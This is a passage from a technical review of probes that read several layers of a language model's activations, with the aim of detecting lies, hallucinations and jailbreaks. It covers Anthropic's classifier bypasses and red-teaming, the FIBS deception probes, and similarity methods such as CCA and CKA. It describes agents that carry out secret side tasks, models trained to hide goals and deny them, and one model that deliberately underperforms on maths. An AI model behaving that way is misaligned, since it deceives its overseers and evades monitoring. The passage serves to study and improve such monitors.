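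### Changes since January 2026

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic writes that it has repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper, and that it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change. It was not aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak (one that works across many questions) since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that red-teamers had reported privately.

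False alarms on harmless science became a more visible problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The system passes blocked requests to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced these cases by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. The announcement doesn't mention probes, but the improvement suggests better training data can remove many false alarms without a new way of combining layers.

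Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the software around a classifier can have the same effect as a jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes such a case from Anthropic's August report. Traffic from people who provide feedback for training ran without the biology classifiers for almost a year because of an "internal use" label. This affected about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people.

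An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives a reason to be cautious about measuring safety by hours of human red-teaming. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The January system might therefore have had weaknesses that 1,736 hours of human effort did not reveal.

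## Attention across layers and tokens: the FIBS deception probes

A concatenated probe applies the same weights to every text, which is a limitation if some lies are easiest to detect in early layers and others in late ones. With attention, the weight on each layer can depend on the activations. A small transformer can also attend across tokens. The FIBS study of deception combined attention across layers with attention across tokens, so it is hard to tell which one helps.

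### CLAP: layers as a sequence

CLAP, or Cross-Layer Attention Probing, treats a model's layers much as a language model treats the words of a sentence. Suresh and colleagues take the activation of the response's last token at each of the L layers and use a learned matrix P to reduce it to 128 numbers:

x(l) = P·h(l)

They put a learned summary vector c in front of the sequence x(1), …, x(L) and run one or two transformer layers over it. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the attention step changes the summary vector to

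c′ = c + Σ α(l)·V·x(l), where α(l) is proportional to e^(q·k(l)), with q = Q·c and k(l) = K·x(l)

The matrices Q, K and V are also learned. A linear classifier turns the final summary vector into a score.

The tests covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and one set of reasoning questions. CLAP raised the AUROC by an average of 0.013 over a linear probe on the last layer, with gains from 0.001 for Vicuna 7B to 0.025 for Gemma 2B. The last layer is a weak baseline, though. In the LayerMix experiments, which used other datasets, moving a linear probe from the last layer to the middle one raised the AUROC by 0.023.

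Suresh and colleagues used stronger baselines to test how well CLAP transfers. They formed 20 pairs of training and test sets from five datasets, trained a logistic regression on every layer, and tried four ways of getting one answer from these probes:

| CLAP compared with | Average gain in AUROC | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|
| The last layer | 3.9% | 0.9% to 6.3% |
| A majority vote of all layers | 3.6% | 1.3% to 5.9% |
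| The layer with the best validation score | 1.4% | −1.6% to 3.6% |
| The most confident layer for each text | 0.7% | −2.2% to 4.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the most recent of the five models, CLAP did worse than both methods that pick a single layer. The majority vote is also a poor substitute for a good ensemble, because it doesn't account for how confident each probe is and counts weak layers as much as strong ones. LayerMix did better than CLAP in all nine of Lee and colleagues' comparisons.

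Another experiment compared CLAP with simpler ways of using all the layers of Llama 7B. One baseline takes the maximum of each dimension over the layers. The other projects each layer's activation with a shared matrix, concatenates the results and applies a linear classifier. The last two columns show the AUROC on questions about which country a city is in, which were not in the training data:

| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
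|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over layers | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Concatenation, 128 numbers per layer | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
| Concatenation, 4,096 numbers per layer | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| CLAP, two transformer layers | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

It makes sense that the two concatenated probes score almost the same. A linear classifier on linearly projected activations is still a weighted sum of the original activations:

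Σ v(l)·(P·h(l)) = Σ (Pᵀv(l))·h(l)

Llama 7B has 32 layers, so the full concatenated probe has 32 weight vectors, which span at most 32 directions. A projection to 128 numbers can therefore represent any such probe exactly, and a wider projection is no more expressive.

Concatenation slightly beats CLAP on familiar questions. Suresh and colleagues report significant gains for CLAP on new questions, but CLAP ties with the wider concatenated probe in one test. In the other, it leads by 0.019, which is less than its standard deviation of 0.026 across training runs. None of these probes is much better than guessing on the city questions.

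They also compared attention over layers with attention over tokens, using Gemma 2B. An attention probe on the last 20 tokens at the best single layer scored 0.777 on TriviaQA and 0.723 on the city questions. CLAP, which used one token and all the layers, scored 0.763 and 0.790. Stacking the token-attention probes from all depths gave 0.773 and 0.664, so adding layers to a token-based probe made transfer worse here. The comparison used one pair of datasets, and the standard deviations on the city questions were around 0.04, so it is weak evidence that attention over layers transfers better.

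Such a detector can flag suspicious answers so that they can be regenerated with a different decoding method. With CLAP as the detector, this raised the share of Alpaca 7B's answers without hallucinations from 39% to 53%. A linear probe on the last layer did nearly as well, at 52%.

### Layers and tokens in image models

Image models provide a cleaner test. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a token that summarises the whole picture. The standard linear probe uses only this summary token at the last layer. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) took two vectors from every layer, the summary token and the average over all patches, and trained an attention probe to combine them. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.54 percentage points over nine models and 20 datasets.

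The study also varied layers, tokens and attention separately. Averaging its results over the 20 datasets gives these gains over the standard probe, in percentage points:

| Activations used | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, summary and average | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| All layers, summary and average | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Last layer, every token | not tested | 5.3 |

When the probes use the same two kinds of vector from each layer, including all layers instead of only the last adds 3.7 points for the attention probe and 2.5 for the linear probe. But an attention probe applied to every token of the last layer does almost as well without the earlier layers.

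The gain from attention over all layers varied widely between datasets. It was 27 points for photographs of house numbers and 13 for traffic signs, but less than half a point for ten everyday object categories and for breeds of cats and dogs. House numbers alone account for a quarter of the total gain across datasets. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers help most with tasks unlike the data used to train the image model, and the attention weights support this. The probe put more weight on the middle layers for satellite images and facial expressions, but relied mainly on the last layers for familiar kinds of photograph.

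Every probe in the study was trained on labelled examples of the task it was tested on, so this isn't a distribution shift for the probe, and the results don't show that attention over layers transfers better to new tasks.

Attention was also less likely than concatenation to reduce performance. The linear probe on all layers concatenated did worse than the standard probe on four of the 20 datasets, probably because it overfit. One of the four had only 1,020 training images for 102 kinds of flower. The attention probe did better than the standard probe, on average, on every dataset.

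### The FIBS dataset

In the deception study *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their probes on far more data than earlier studies had. The dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts have a falsehood in the final response.

The FIBS labels cover only knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids the question of whether the model intends to deceive. Nearly all the training examples are contextual falsehoods, where the statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. Anyone can label these from the text, and the labels apply to any competent model. An introspective falsehood contradicts something that only the model's training or further questioning could reveal, such as a hidden goal. The main question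 about transfer is whether a probe trained on contextual falsehoods detects introspective ones.

About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply to the added question. Using all four combinations prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting whether the earlier answer was false. Another 18% of the transcripts come from settings in which models produced the lies, such as deception games or instructions to lie.

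An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The dataset is artificial in other respects. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and other models wrote almost all the text, so the probed model mostly processes lies it did not produce.

### Four probes on the same six layers

All four probes use six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. They differ in how they combine these layers and in which tokens they use. The parameter counts are for Qwen3.5 397B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

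| Probe | Tokens | Combination of layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Last token | Average of six logistic regressions | 25,000 |
| MLPEnsemble | Last token | Average of six small neural networks | 6.3 million |
| EFC | Last user and assistant turns | Concatenation at each token | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Last user and assistant turns | Attention over layers | 7.3 million |

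Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted early-fusion covariance (EFC) from unpublished code by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Most rules for combining tokens take an average or a maximum, but covariance pooling also uses how features vary together from token to token. Suppose two features have the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on the two tokens of one text, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on the two tokens of another. Both features average zero in both texts, so a probe on the averages can't distinguish the texts, but the covariance is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

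At each token t, EFC concatenates the normalised activations of the six layers into a vector f(t). One learned matrix reduces this vector to 64 numbers, which the probe averages over the n tokens to get μ. Another learned matrix W gives g(t) = W·f(t), also with 64 numbers, and the probe computes the covariance

C = (1/n) Σₜ (g(t) − ḡ)(g(t) − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the mean of g(t). It moves C 10% of the way towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the estimate more stable for short texts, and takes the matrix square root S. The square root keeps a few directions with very large variance from dominating. The score is then

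s = w·(z; μ) + b, where zₖ = aₖᵀ·S·bₖ for k = 1, …, 256

with learned vectors aₖ and bₖ. If the weights on z are zero, this reduces to a linear probe on the concatenated layers, averaged over tokens, much like Anthropic's jailbreak probe. The covariance part can also detect when a feature of an early layer and a feature of a late layer tend to appear on the same tokens. EFC ignores the order of the tokens.

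The axial probe keeps the full grid of tokens and layers. It reduces each activation to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that identifies the layer. Each of its four blocks first attends across tokens within each layer, using only the current and earlier tokens, and then attends across the layers at each token. This takes less computation than attending over the whole grid at once. For 20 tokens and six layers, it compares about 6 × 20² + 20 × 6² = 3,120 pairs of positions, whereas full attention would compare 120² = 14,400. A summary vector at the final token gives the score.

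To use the probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and fill in the answer themselves. They score the transcript once with "Yes." and once with "No." and take the difference, called the contrast score. Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. They compare the probes with a baseline called the self-report. This is the log-probability the model gives to the answer that admits deception, minus the log-probability it gives to the answer that denies it. The self-report needs no training and no activations.

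### Results on AI agents

The main tests involve AI agents that use software tools to carry out tasks from two existing benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent also has secret instructions to do something the user did not ask for. After every step, the researchers add a question about whether the agent has done anything outside its task. The probe should give a high score from the first such action onward, and a low score on earlier steps and in honest runs.

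On Qwen3.5 397B, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that saw only the text of the agent's actions. On BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes were not trained on either set of tasks. In most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98, the MLPEnsemble 0.94 and the LinearEnsemble 0.89.

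The probes differed much more at a strict threshold. On Qwen3.5 397B, at a 1% false-positive rate, EFC detected 73% of the steps that should raise an alarm, the axial probe 50% and the MLPEnsemble only 22%. The best design also changed from model to model. These are the shares detected on SHADE-Arena for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3:

| Model | LinearEnsemble | MLPEnsemble | EFC | Axial |
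|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano, 30B | 19% | 23% | 3% | 9% |
| Nemotron-3 Super, 120B | 16% | 29% | 33% | 39% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, 550B | 46% | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 16% | 31% | 65% | 61% |

The paper recommends EFC or the axial probe, which is reasonable given the results on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 397B. But the choice depends on the model, since the simplest probe did best on the largest Nemotron model.

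The MLPEnsemble does poorly on Kimi K3 partly because of its training settings. The researchers tuned each probe on Qwen3.5 397B and used the same settings everywhere. On Kimi K3, better settings would have raised the average AUROC of the MLP probes on held-out FIBS examples from 0.917 to 0.946. The linear probes already had the best settings in the available range, so tuning within that range does not explain their low score. The ensembles also did worse than the axial and EFC probes on BashArena, where the axial and EFC probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on Kimi K3 and the ensembles 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the question.

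Training on the full set instead of 39,000 transcripts raised the SHADE-Arena AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and large model, mostly by 0.01 or less. On Qwen3.5 397B, with the total fixed at 39,000 transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

The figures for strict thresholds overstate the probes' advantage over text monitors. The monitors give a score from 0 to 100, and some give 100 very often. On 5 to 12% of the harmless BashArena steps, GPT-6.1 Sol either gave the maximum score or had its request blocked, so no threshold could produce a 1% false-positive rate. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge about 16% of Qwen3.5 397B's steps on SHADE-Arena. The monitors also did not see the agent's secret instructions, while the activations the probes read probably depend on them. The steps before the first forbidden action partly control for this, because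 the agent already has its instructions at that point.

A false-positive rate of 1% per step would still cause many false alarms. Honest SHADE-Arena runs of Qwen3.5 397B had about 31 steps each, so if the errors were independent, 27% of honest runs would trigger at least one alarm. Errors within a run probably cluster, so the true share should be lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, which an operator could not do. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

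### Lies that the text does not reveal

Three further tests use introspective falsehoods. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question the same way all ten times, and then sees a supposed answer key. Sometimes the model changes its answer after seeing the key. It is then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and the probe has to tell whether "yes" is a lie. The axial and EFC probes consistently beat the two ensembles here. But in the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the self-report were both close to perfect. A text monitor that can answer the questions itself would also have some evidence, because a key that contradicts the model's settled answer is probably wrong.

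Another test uses politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often give false answers. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Casademunt and colleagues' best single-layer probe scored only 0.553 on similar questions with an older Qwen model. The new test was easier in one respect, because it kept only answers that a judge rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly true. The judge was a Claude model given only the text, so a monitor without the same censorship can detect these lies from the text alone.

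The hardest test uses eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe has to separate false denials of the model's own goal from true denials of goals it doesn't have. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that secretly assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately answers maths questions wrongly in English.

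The self-report did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the axial probe. At a 2% false-positive rate, the self-report caught a median of 39% of lies and the axial probe 40%. So a probe with 7.6 million parameters and activations from six layers had no clear advantage over two probabilities from the model's output. But on the agent tasks, the best probe detected more than the self-report did for each of the three largest models.

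The probe's poor result on the model that fails at maths may not be simply the probe's fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model does not necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation. But the example also turns the model's denial into a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained on, so the higher score doesn't settle what the model believed without the example.

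Another of the eight models tests whether the same denial gets a different score when it is true. This model promotes a fictional cloud company, but only if its instructions mark the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, which were true. This is strong evidence that the probe responds to more than the wording. Still, its AUROC for free users was 0.75, while a pure lie detector should score about 0.5. Some of the separation must therefore come from something other than lying, perhaps the topic of the question or a goal that remains partly active.

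### More layers or more tokens?

All four probes use the same six layers, so these results don't show that using six layers is better than using one. Comparing the probes doesn't isolate the benefit of combining layers jointly either, because the axial and EFC probes also use more tokens. The appendices list ablations of the added question, the written reasoning, and the amount and variety of training data, but none that varies the layers alone.

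Parameter count is easier to rule out as the sole explanation, because EFC has about half as many parameters as the MLPEnsemble and still does much better on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 397B.

The additional tokens may matter less than they seem to. In the agent tests, the last two turns contain only the added question and a one-word answer, so no probe directly uses the activations on the agent's actions. A language model reads text from left to right, so the activations on the question are the same whether "Yes" or "No" follows. In a plain average over tokens, the question activations would add the same amount to both scores and largely cancel in the contrast. They could still contribute through covariance and attention, which can combine them with the activations on the answer.

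The results on familiar data suggest that the last token holds more of the signal in some models than in others. On held-out FIBS examples, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.969 for Nemotron-3 Ultra, 0.925 for Qwen3.5 397B and 0.923 for Kimi K3. Nemotron-3 Ultra is also the only one of the three where the ensembles detected more than the axial and EFC probes at a strict threshold. This could be because part of the signal in the other two models is on earlier tokens, or because it is spread over several layers in a way that separate probes miss. Three models are too few to rule out coincidence.

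Two more probes could separate these explanations. A linear probe on the concatenated last-token activations of the six layers would show how much using the layers together helps when only one token is used. An axial probe on a single layer, with all the tokens of the last two turns, would show how much of the advantage remains without the other five layers.

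## What layers share: canonical correlation analysis and subspace probes

Most of the detectors described so far use labelled examples to learn what to take from each layer. A shared-subspace probe first finds, without labels, directions whose values correlate across layers, and then trains a small classifier on those values alone. The first step usually uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. Neural network researchers mostly use CCA to measure how similar two layers are, and their work has exposed several of its weaknesses.

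### Canonical correlation

Run a model on n texts and store the activations of two layers in matrices X and Y, with one row per text and each column's mean subtracted. CCA looks for weights w on the first layer and s on the second such that the scores Xw and Ys correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = wᵀΣ₁₂s / √(wᵀΣ₁₁w · sᵀΣ₂₂s)

Here Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are the covariance matrices of the two layers, and Σ₁₂ holds the covariances between them. After the best pair of directions, CCA finds the next best pair whose scores are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show that all the pairs come from a single singular value decomposition, of the matrix

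Σ₁₁^(−1/2) Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂^(−1/2)

Its singular values are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest.

Suppose the first layer holds two numbers, a and b, and the second holds a + b and 100b. Dividing 100b by 100 gives b, and subtracting b from a + b gives a, so both canonical correlations are 1. Any invertible linear change to a layer leaves the CCA correlations the same. This makes sense for comparing what linear probes can detect, because a retrained probe could undo the change. It suits probes with a penalty on large weights less well. If a layer shrinks a direction a hundredfold, a probe needs weights a hundred times larger to use it, and the penalty discourages that.

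### Three ways to turn the correlations into one number

When layers have thousands of dimensions, CCA returns thousands of correlations, many for directions that hardly matter. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) first reduced each layer to the directions that explain 99% of its variance, then ran CCA and averaged the correlations. They tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To find the important directions in a layer of 512 neurons, they compared it with the same layer in a second network trained from a different random start. The top 25 directions alone gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

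Morcos and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the first layer's scores on the i-th canonical direction, one for each text, and zⱼ the values of its j-th neuron. The weight of ρᵢ is proportional to

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·zⱼ|

so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the layer's activity. In a synthetic test with a known amount of shared signal, the plain average fell as the researchers added noise dimensions, while the weighted one stayed almost constant. SVCCA came out in between.

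Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the layers through the texts instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of texts at the first layer, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA measures how well these two tables match:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

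where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The measures differ in which changes to a layer they ignore:

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear change |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear change, if the variance cut still keeps the same subspace |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling |

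CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, so it can miss a small signal completely. Say that two layers each have a topic direction with 97% of the variance and a lying direction with the other 3%. If the layers agree perfectly on the topic but their lying scores are unrelated, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and

CKA = 0.97² / (0.97² + 0.03²) = 0.999

If the two layers agree on lying and not on the topic, the canonical correlations are again 1 and 0, but CKA is 0.001. The 3% share of the variance is realistic, since the direction Lee and colleagues found for made-up answers accounted for even less.

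Kornblith and colleagues argue that large directions deserve this weight because networks trained from different random starts tend to share them. They tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, checking whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in another copy. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA and at most 10.6% for plain CCA.

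The advantage was less consistent in transformers, the type of network behind language models. On 75,804 tokens from a translation model, all the measures matched layers far better than chance. For activations from the residual stream, the better version of CCA matched 95.2% of the layers, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA and 98.1% for a nonlinear form of CKA.

### The problem of too few examples

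A typical probing dataset might have 500 texts, with 4,096 activations per text at each layer. CCA then finds a perfect correlation between any two generic layers, even if one contains only random numbers.

A weight vector gives the 500 texts a list of 500 scores. The scores sum to zero because the activations are centred, so the list has 499 degrees of freedom. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has more than enough weights to produce any such list. So for any w on the first layer, some s on the second gives exactly the same scores, and all 499 canonical correlations equal 1. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure that is unaffected by invertible linear changes has this problem once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples. A linear probe can fit any labels on a small training set for the same reason.

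Having slightly more texts than dimensions is not enough. For two unrelated layers of p dimensions each, the average squared canonical correlation is about p/(n − 1), the expected squared length of a unit vector after projection onto a random p-dimensional subspace. For p = 4,096, this gives:

| Texts | Average squared correlation between unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 (too few texts for the formula) |
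| 5,000 | 0.82 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 |
| 500,000 | 0.008 |

With 5,000 texts, at least 3,193 of the correlations are still exactly 1, because two 4,096-dimensional subspaces of a 4,999-dimensional space must share at least that many dimensions.

Reducing each layer to its 50 largest components first greatly lowers the correlations that arise by chance. With 500 texts, the average squared correlation between unrelated layers falls to 0.10. But according to random matrix theory, the largest correlation would still be about 0.60, so a researcher who looked only at the top pair could easily mistake noise for a shared signal.

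A permutation test estimates how much correlation CCA finds by chance. It shuffles the rows of one matrix, so that row 12 of X no longer belongs to the same text as row 12 of Y, and runs CCA again. Any correlation that remains is due to chance. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a threshold that the real correlations should exceed. Another check is to find the directions on half the texts and measure their correlations on the other half.

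Comparisons of subspaces need a similar baseline. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's internal signal of its own accuracy shares directions with the confidence it states. They reduced the activations to 200 dimensions, found ten directions that predicted each quantity, and measured the angles between the two subspaces. Across layers, the mean angle ranged from 76.0° to 79.6°. Perpendicular subspaces would give 90°, but random subspaces of the same size average 79.1°, so the measured angles are close to what chance would produce.

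CKA still gives different scores to different layers when texts are scarce, but it is also biased. With 500 texts, two layers of unrelated noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would have a linear CKA of about 4,096/(4,096 + 500) = 0.89. The bias is smaller for real activations because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions. Kornblith and colleagues also mention an unbiased estimator for the quantity that CKA normalises.

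Having too few neurons causes the opposite error. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) analyses this problem, which arises in neuroscience because researchers can record only a small part of a brain region. The estimated main directions of the activity mix with minor ones, so CKA and a version of CCA limited to the top ten components both underestimate similarity. In one simulation with 30 neurons and 200 stimuli, the underestimation reversed the ranking of two models by their similarity to the simulated brain.

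Kang and colleagues correct for the mixing by assuming that the variances of the true directions follow a power law. In simulations of two identical populations, their estimate came close to the correct similarity of 1 with only about 20 neurons. They tested the method on an image network and on recordings from primate visual cortex. In language models, researchers can read every number in an activation, so this bias matters only if they save storage by keeping a small random projection of each activation, and having too few texts is the more common problem.

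### Why layers of one model look alike

Because every layer of a language model adds to the same residual stream, neighbouring layers share most of their content even if they compute unrelated things. If every layer added an independent vector with a tenth of the original stream's variance, the stream's correlation with the original would be 0.95 after one layer and 0.71 after ten.

Image networks with residual connections also show this. Raghu and colleagues found that some layers were highly similar to earlier ones and attributed this to the connections. Kornblith and colleagues found that activations taken after each addition resemble one another, while those inside the blocks, before the addition, do not. High similarity between two points in the residual stream is therefore not evidence that the layers perform the same computation.

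In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the layers within each of six language models. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the prompt gives example descriptions followed by the right word, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", and then a new description for which the model must supply the word. They took the last token's activations, kept the directions that explain 95% of each layer's variance, and measured how much these directions overlap between layers.

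In Llama 3.1 70B, overlap was low among the early layers and high from around layers 36 to 40 onward. The other models showed the same pattern, but it began at quite different depths. These are the layers that the researchers selected as sharing a subspace, and the subspace's size by the method described below:

| Model | Selected layers | Start, as share of depth | Numbers per activation | Size of shared subspace |
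|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38–79 | 48% | 8,192 | 1,180 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16–31 | 50% | 4,096 | 1,250 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16–31 | 50% | 4,096 | 1,245 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50–63 | 78% | 5,120 | 1,221 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–28 | 79% | 3,584 | 1,292 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32–36 | 89% | 2,048 | 1,537 |

The layers most similar to each other are not necessarily the best ones to probe. In Qwen2.5 7B, the shared subspace covers layers 22 to 28, while LayerMix selected layers 17 to 21 for detecting made-up answers on TruthfulQA. The tasks differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but a monitor built on layers 22 to 28 would have left out all five layers that did best in cross-validation.

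### A subspace shared by many layers

Ordinary CCA compares two layers. Generalised CCA, which dates from the 1960s, handles any number by looking for one set of scores that every layer can reproduce. Xu and colleagues define it as choosing a matrix G, with one row per text and r columns, and weights W(l) for each layer l, so as to minimise

Σ ‖G − X(l)·W(l)‖², subject to GᵀG = I

The constraint gives every column length 1 and makes the columns perpendicular, which rules out the trivial solution of setting everything to zero. The procedure has five steps:

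1. Choose the layers, here those with high overlap in the first comparison.
2. For each layer, compute P(l) = X(l)·(X(l)ᵀX(l) + λI)⁻¹·X(l)ᵀ. Multiplying P(l) by any list of target scores gives the best fit to those scores from layer l, with a penalty λ of 0.01 on large weights.
3. Add up the matrices P(l) and take the eigenvectors of the sum with the largest eigenvalues. These are the columns of G. With 42 layers, an eigenvalue near 42 means that every layer can reproduce that column almost perfectly.
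4. Set the number of columns r with a permutation test. Shuffle the texts separately in each layer, recompute the eigenvalues, and repeat 500 times. Keep as many columns as there are real eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones at the same rank.
5. Fit the weights W(l) that best reproduce G from each layer.

The matrix G covers only the texts used to build it. For a new text, multiplying its activation at layer l by W(l) gives r numbers. One could build a monitor by averaging these numbers over the layers and training a logistic regression on the result, as in the subspace design for the three-layer model. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether the model uses the subspace to find the right word, and did not build such a monitor.

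Their evidence that it does comes from interventions. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, they replaced the descriptions in the examples with mismatched ones, which made the correct answer less likely. They then restored only the part of the activation in the subspace, using its value from a run with the correct prompt. Around layer 40, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability. When they corrupted the new description instead, restoring the subspace component recovered up to 98%. Removing that component hurt the model's answers, and keeping only that component preserved nearly normal performance in most layers. The effects were weaker in the smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B random subspaces often did as well or better.

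The size of the subspace is harder to interpret because the small-sample problem applies here too. The reverse dictionary has only 1,854 objects, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the six models. Without a penalty, every layer, shuffled or not, could reproduce any set of scores perfectly. Only λ prevents this, and at 0.01 it noticeably affects only directions along which the activations hardly vary. The researchers seem to have applied generalised CCA to the full activations, since they describe a variance cut only for the earlier comparison of layers.

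The shared subspace has 1,180 dimensions, which is small compared with 8,192, but the data could not have supported more than 1,853. When the researchers tried 2,048 dimensions, agreement across layers dropped sharply. They interpret the extra directions as less consistently shared, but having more directions than objects would probably also cause a drop.

The interventions don't depend on this permutation test, but their baseline is weak. A random subspace of 1,180 dimensions contains on average only 14% of an activation's squared length, whereas the shared subspace probably contains most of the variation between objects. The 1,180 directions with the largest variance would be a stronger baseline. If they did equally well, choosing directions by agreement between layers would have no advantage over choosing them by variance.

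### Two versions of the same proof

CCA can also find what two kinds of text have in common in one layer's activations. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) pair proofs in ordinary English with the same proofs in logical symbols, and look for directions along which the activations for the two versions are correlated.

Fang and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each proof. They reduced each version's activations to the components that explain 98% of the variance, ran CCA, and kept the 32 directions with the highest correlations. They then mapped the directions for the English version back into the original activation space and made them perpendicular, which gave a matrix U with 32 columns. Reducing the activations first removes many low-variance directions that CCA could otherwise match by chance. To compare layers, they measured the correlations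 on 500 proofs not used to fit the directions. Agreement between the two versions was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the top.

They use the subspace mainly for steering. While the model reasons, they strengthen the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. Across five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and four test settings, this raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 percentage points over the same prompt without steering. A subspace learned from artificial proofs about invented creatures also improved results by 2.6 to 4.4 points on questions based on Chinese civil service exams.

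They also tried something closer to monitoring. For an activation h, they compute the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace:

E = ‖Uᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

The average of E over the reasoning tokens is used to score whether the answer is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, this score had an AUROC of 0.644 on 500 test problems at the best layer. It needs no answers labelled right or wrong, but it is a weak detector. Picking the best layer on the test problems makes the AUROC slightly too high, and its sampling error is around 0.03. Fang and colleagues did not compare the score with a trained probe.

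It is also unclear whether the score measures logic. Names and concepts had the highest values of E, while negations and quantifiers such as "every" had lower ones. This is expected from CCA, since both versions of a proof are about the same creatures and properties. Wrong answers in this test often came from reasoning that got stuck in loops, repeating phrases such as "we cannot conclude anything". Such phrases contain few names or concepts, so they could lower the average regardless of whether the logic is right.

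### Would a shared subspace make a good monitor?

None of the studies described here compares a CCA-based safety probe with single-layer and averaged probes. The case for such a probe is therefore theoretical, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

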